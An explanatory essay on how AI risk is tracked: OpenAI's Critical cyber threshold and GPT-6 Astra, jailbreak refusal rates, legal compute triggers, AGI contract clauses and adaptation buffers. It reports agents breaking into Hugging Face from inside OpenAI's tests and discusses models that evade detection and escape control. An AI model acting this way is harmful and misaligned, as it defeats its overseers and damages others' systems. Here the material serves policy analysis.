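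Forethought finds neither argument very convincing. Today's AI already seems close to what some important transformations would need, and technologies rarely improve in large jumps. New tools can spread quickly, and some need few direct users. For example, journalists could use an automated forecasting system in articles that millions of people read. Forethought also thinks that work on other paths can achieve a lot, and that many proposals for the silent path are underwhelming, though it calls this a subjective judgement.

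The argument about achieving more depends on how likely the silent path is. If its probability is p, work that helps only on that path has to do more than (1 − p) / p times as much good there as other work would do on the other paths. That threshold is about 2.3 times as much good if the probability is 30%, and nine times if it is 10%. Work that helps on every path, such as improving computer security, avoids this problem.

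Evidence from 2026 affects both arguments. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes very rapid progress more plausible. But the dangers of automated research now get more attention. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" this research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States and China develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. A letter and recommendations aren't preparation, but the silent path is no longer almost entirely ignored.

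### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

AI companies already plan around particular abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published safety policies for frontier models. Every policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, which are specified abilities that trigger safeguards or other action.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model that reaches High in any area needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

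| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
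| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

A system only has to reach a threshold in one area, so these thresholds can catch a system that is dangerous at one thing and poor at others. GPT-6 Astra is the best example so far. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September that Astra had become the first model to reach it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. It also found a way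 to give an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added safeguards to the version for general release. It could do this without deciding whether Astra matched people at everything else. However, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the precautions may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

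Reaching a threshold triggers safeguards but doesn't guarantee that they work. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses software to monitor requests and restricts risky accounts.

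OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has followed its rules. The 2025 framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The company says its new safeguards were sufficient. The framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

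### Dangers that the thresholds can miss

OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list because it doesn't fit these criteria, and surveillance isn't on the list either. The political harm from both is usually gradual and hard to measure, so an AI could be extremely good at persuasion or surveillance and still not reach any of the thresholds.

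Testers can also underestimate an ability that is on the list. People often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, for example by giving it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI has a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with laws in California and the European Union. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the dangers OpenAI assesses. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and hasn't defined separate levels for it. It has three levels for loss of control, but the upper two still depend on comparisons with people. A model reaches the middle level if it is broadly equivalent to an expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection. To reach the highest level, it must outperform the best experts at most complex projects.

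These levels suit an AI whose abilities improve together better than one like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were good at getting around barriers but had poor judgement. Such a system could escape control while still being too unreliable at long projects to reach the middle level. OpenAI says most of these levels are exploratory and may change a lot.

### Anthropic's test of research speed

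Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. A system that is useful only for AI research can therefore meet it, however badly the system compares with a human researcher. The threshold doesn't cover the danger of AI helping people make weapons, so a company that uses it also needs other thresholds.

The test is also hard to apply, because a company has to separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra staff and computers. If the company waits until it is sure, the faster research may already have produced a much more capable model.

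The speed chosen for a threshold matters too. OpenAI's example of its Critical level is completing in four weeks an improvement that took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that cut the time to ten weeks would double its pace but still fall well short of the fivefold increase that OpenAI's measure requires.

### Legal triggers based on computing power and revenue

Legislators have chosen triggers that are easier to measure. Under the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

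Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will take, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. The most capable general-purpose models usually take a lot of computing power to train, so a trigger based on computing power is likely to catch a model with one dangerous ability even if no tester has found that ability yet.

But it can miss a specialised system. A model that could only design pathogens would not count as general-purpose, however much computing power its developer used. Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger, because a small laboratory with no customers could build a dangerous model and a large company has high revenue whether or not its model is dangerous.

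Any fixed limit on computing power also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the computing power needed for it halves every nine months. After about two and a half years, a developer could reproduce the ability with less than 10^25 FLOP, which is below both legal limits. The European Commission can partly correct for this by extending its rules to a model below the limit that it judges equally capable.

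Legal duties can cover smaller harms than a company's own policy does. The framework OpenAI wrote for these laws includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the figures in its *Preparedness Framework*. Regulators can use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and tests of particular abilities to decide what those developers must do next.

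### AGI in contracts and promises

For years, AGI mattered legally because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work, was open to dispute. The later definition, based on profits, was easier to check but had little to do with general ability. It could include a narrow system that was profitable enough and exclude a dangerous one that earned nothing.

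Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, the revenue-sharing agreement would have ended once the independent experts confirmed AGI. If they confirmed it before 2030, Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 replaced this arrangement:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
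- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft no longer pays a share of its revenue to OpenAI.

Quartz (2026) gives OpenAI's share as 20% and says Microsoft no longer has to assess whether AGI has arrived before working out what the companies owe. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right, though he relies on the announcement rather than the contract.

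It was unclear whether OpenAI's deal with Amazon had a similar clause. In February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) repeated a report that $35 billion of the money might depend on an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. GeekWire found that the official filings concealed one of the events that would force Amazon to pay. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid in full by August, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon could also buy the shares whenever it chose, so the payment doesn't show that the concealed event had happened.

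In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter was still online in August 2026, but Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles from April omit the promise, so it is unclear whether the company would keep it. OpenAI also predicts in the charter that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI". If so, a promise that takes effect only near AGI can't protect people from the earlier effects.

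### Adaptation buffers

Once a frontier model gains a dangerous ability, cheaper and less restricted models usually take time to catch up. The AI policy researcher Toner (2025) calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. People can use it to prepare because they know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI.

Toner points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. A government that controls advanced chips may therefore be able to limit who builds the most capable models, but it can't keep a particular hacking ability rare for long. She writes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

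For this reason, she rejects a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to prevent terrorists indefinitely from getting models they could misuse. As the models became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people, and the controls would still become less effective.

A buffer is useful only if it is long enough. Suppose tests in January 2027 show that AI will soon be able to attack a certain kind of hospital software, and anyone can download a model that does so by January 2029. If hospitals need three years to replace the software, they will be a year late. Toner suggests two ways to gain time:

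- Developers can delay the wide release of the ability, for example by keeping the most capable models private for longer.
- Researchers can forecast the ability earlier, so that hospitals start sooner.

During the buffer, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help essential services improve their security. Toner offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar case for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who can use them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

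OpenAI's limited release of Astra creates a buffer of this kind. The company plans to give more defenders access to the model's advanced hacking abilities after the first tests, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI improves very quickly or several dangers arrive at once. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She does not claim that adaptation would work against an AI that tried to take over. A buffer that lasts until release also offers no protection against a model that causes harm during development, as in the July incident, when the agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests.

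### The costs of dropping a single milestone

A list of thresholds is harder to explain than one milestone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has six thresholds. If each of the twelve companies that METR counted had six, the public would have to keep track of 72. Most people can understand "machines can do everything we can" without knowing about software flaws or laboratory methods.

A single milestone can also give governments, companies and voters a common event to prepare for. But it encourages competition as well as caution. Euronews quotes Altman as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". A company that expects an enormous advantage from reaching AGI first has a reason to hurry. It has less reason to hurry towards a hacking threshold, because reaching one mainly brings extra duties.

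More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If a company tests a harmless model against 20 thresholds, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. People may stop taking the alarms seriously, or companies may make the tests less sensitive to avoid false alarms. It makes sense to set thresholds only for abilities whose discovery would change what someone does.

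The most serious drawback of a list is that it includes only dangers somebody has thought of. Testing a broad sample of abilities would help, and a sudden change in Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index could prompt testers to look for the cause. However, the index could stay the same while a single dangerous ability improved, so testers would also have to examine the separate scores.

Planners can also keep the human-level milestone as a backstop. An AI that matched people at nearly everything would probably have dangerous abilities that nobody had listed. A company could therefore promise to apply its strictest safeguards to any such system, even if it had not reached a specific threshold. The public would still have a milestone it can understand, and nobody would have to wait for that milestone before acting on hacking or biological weapons.
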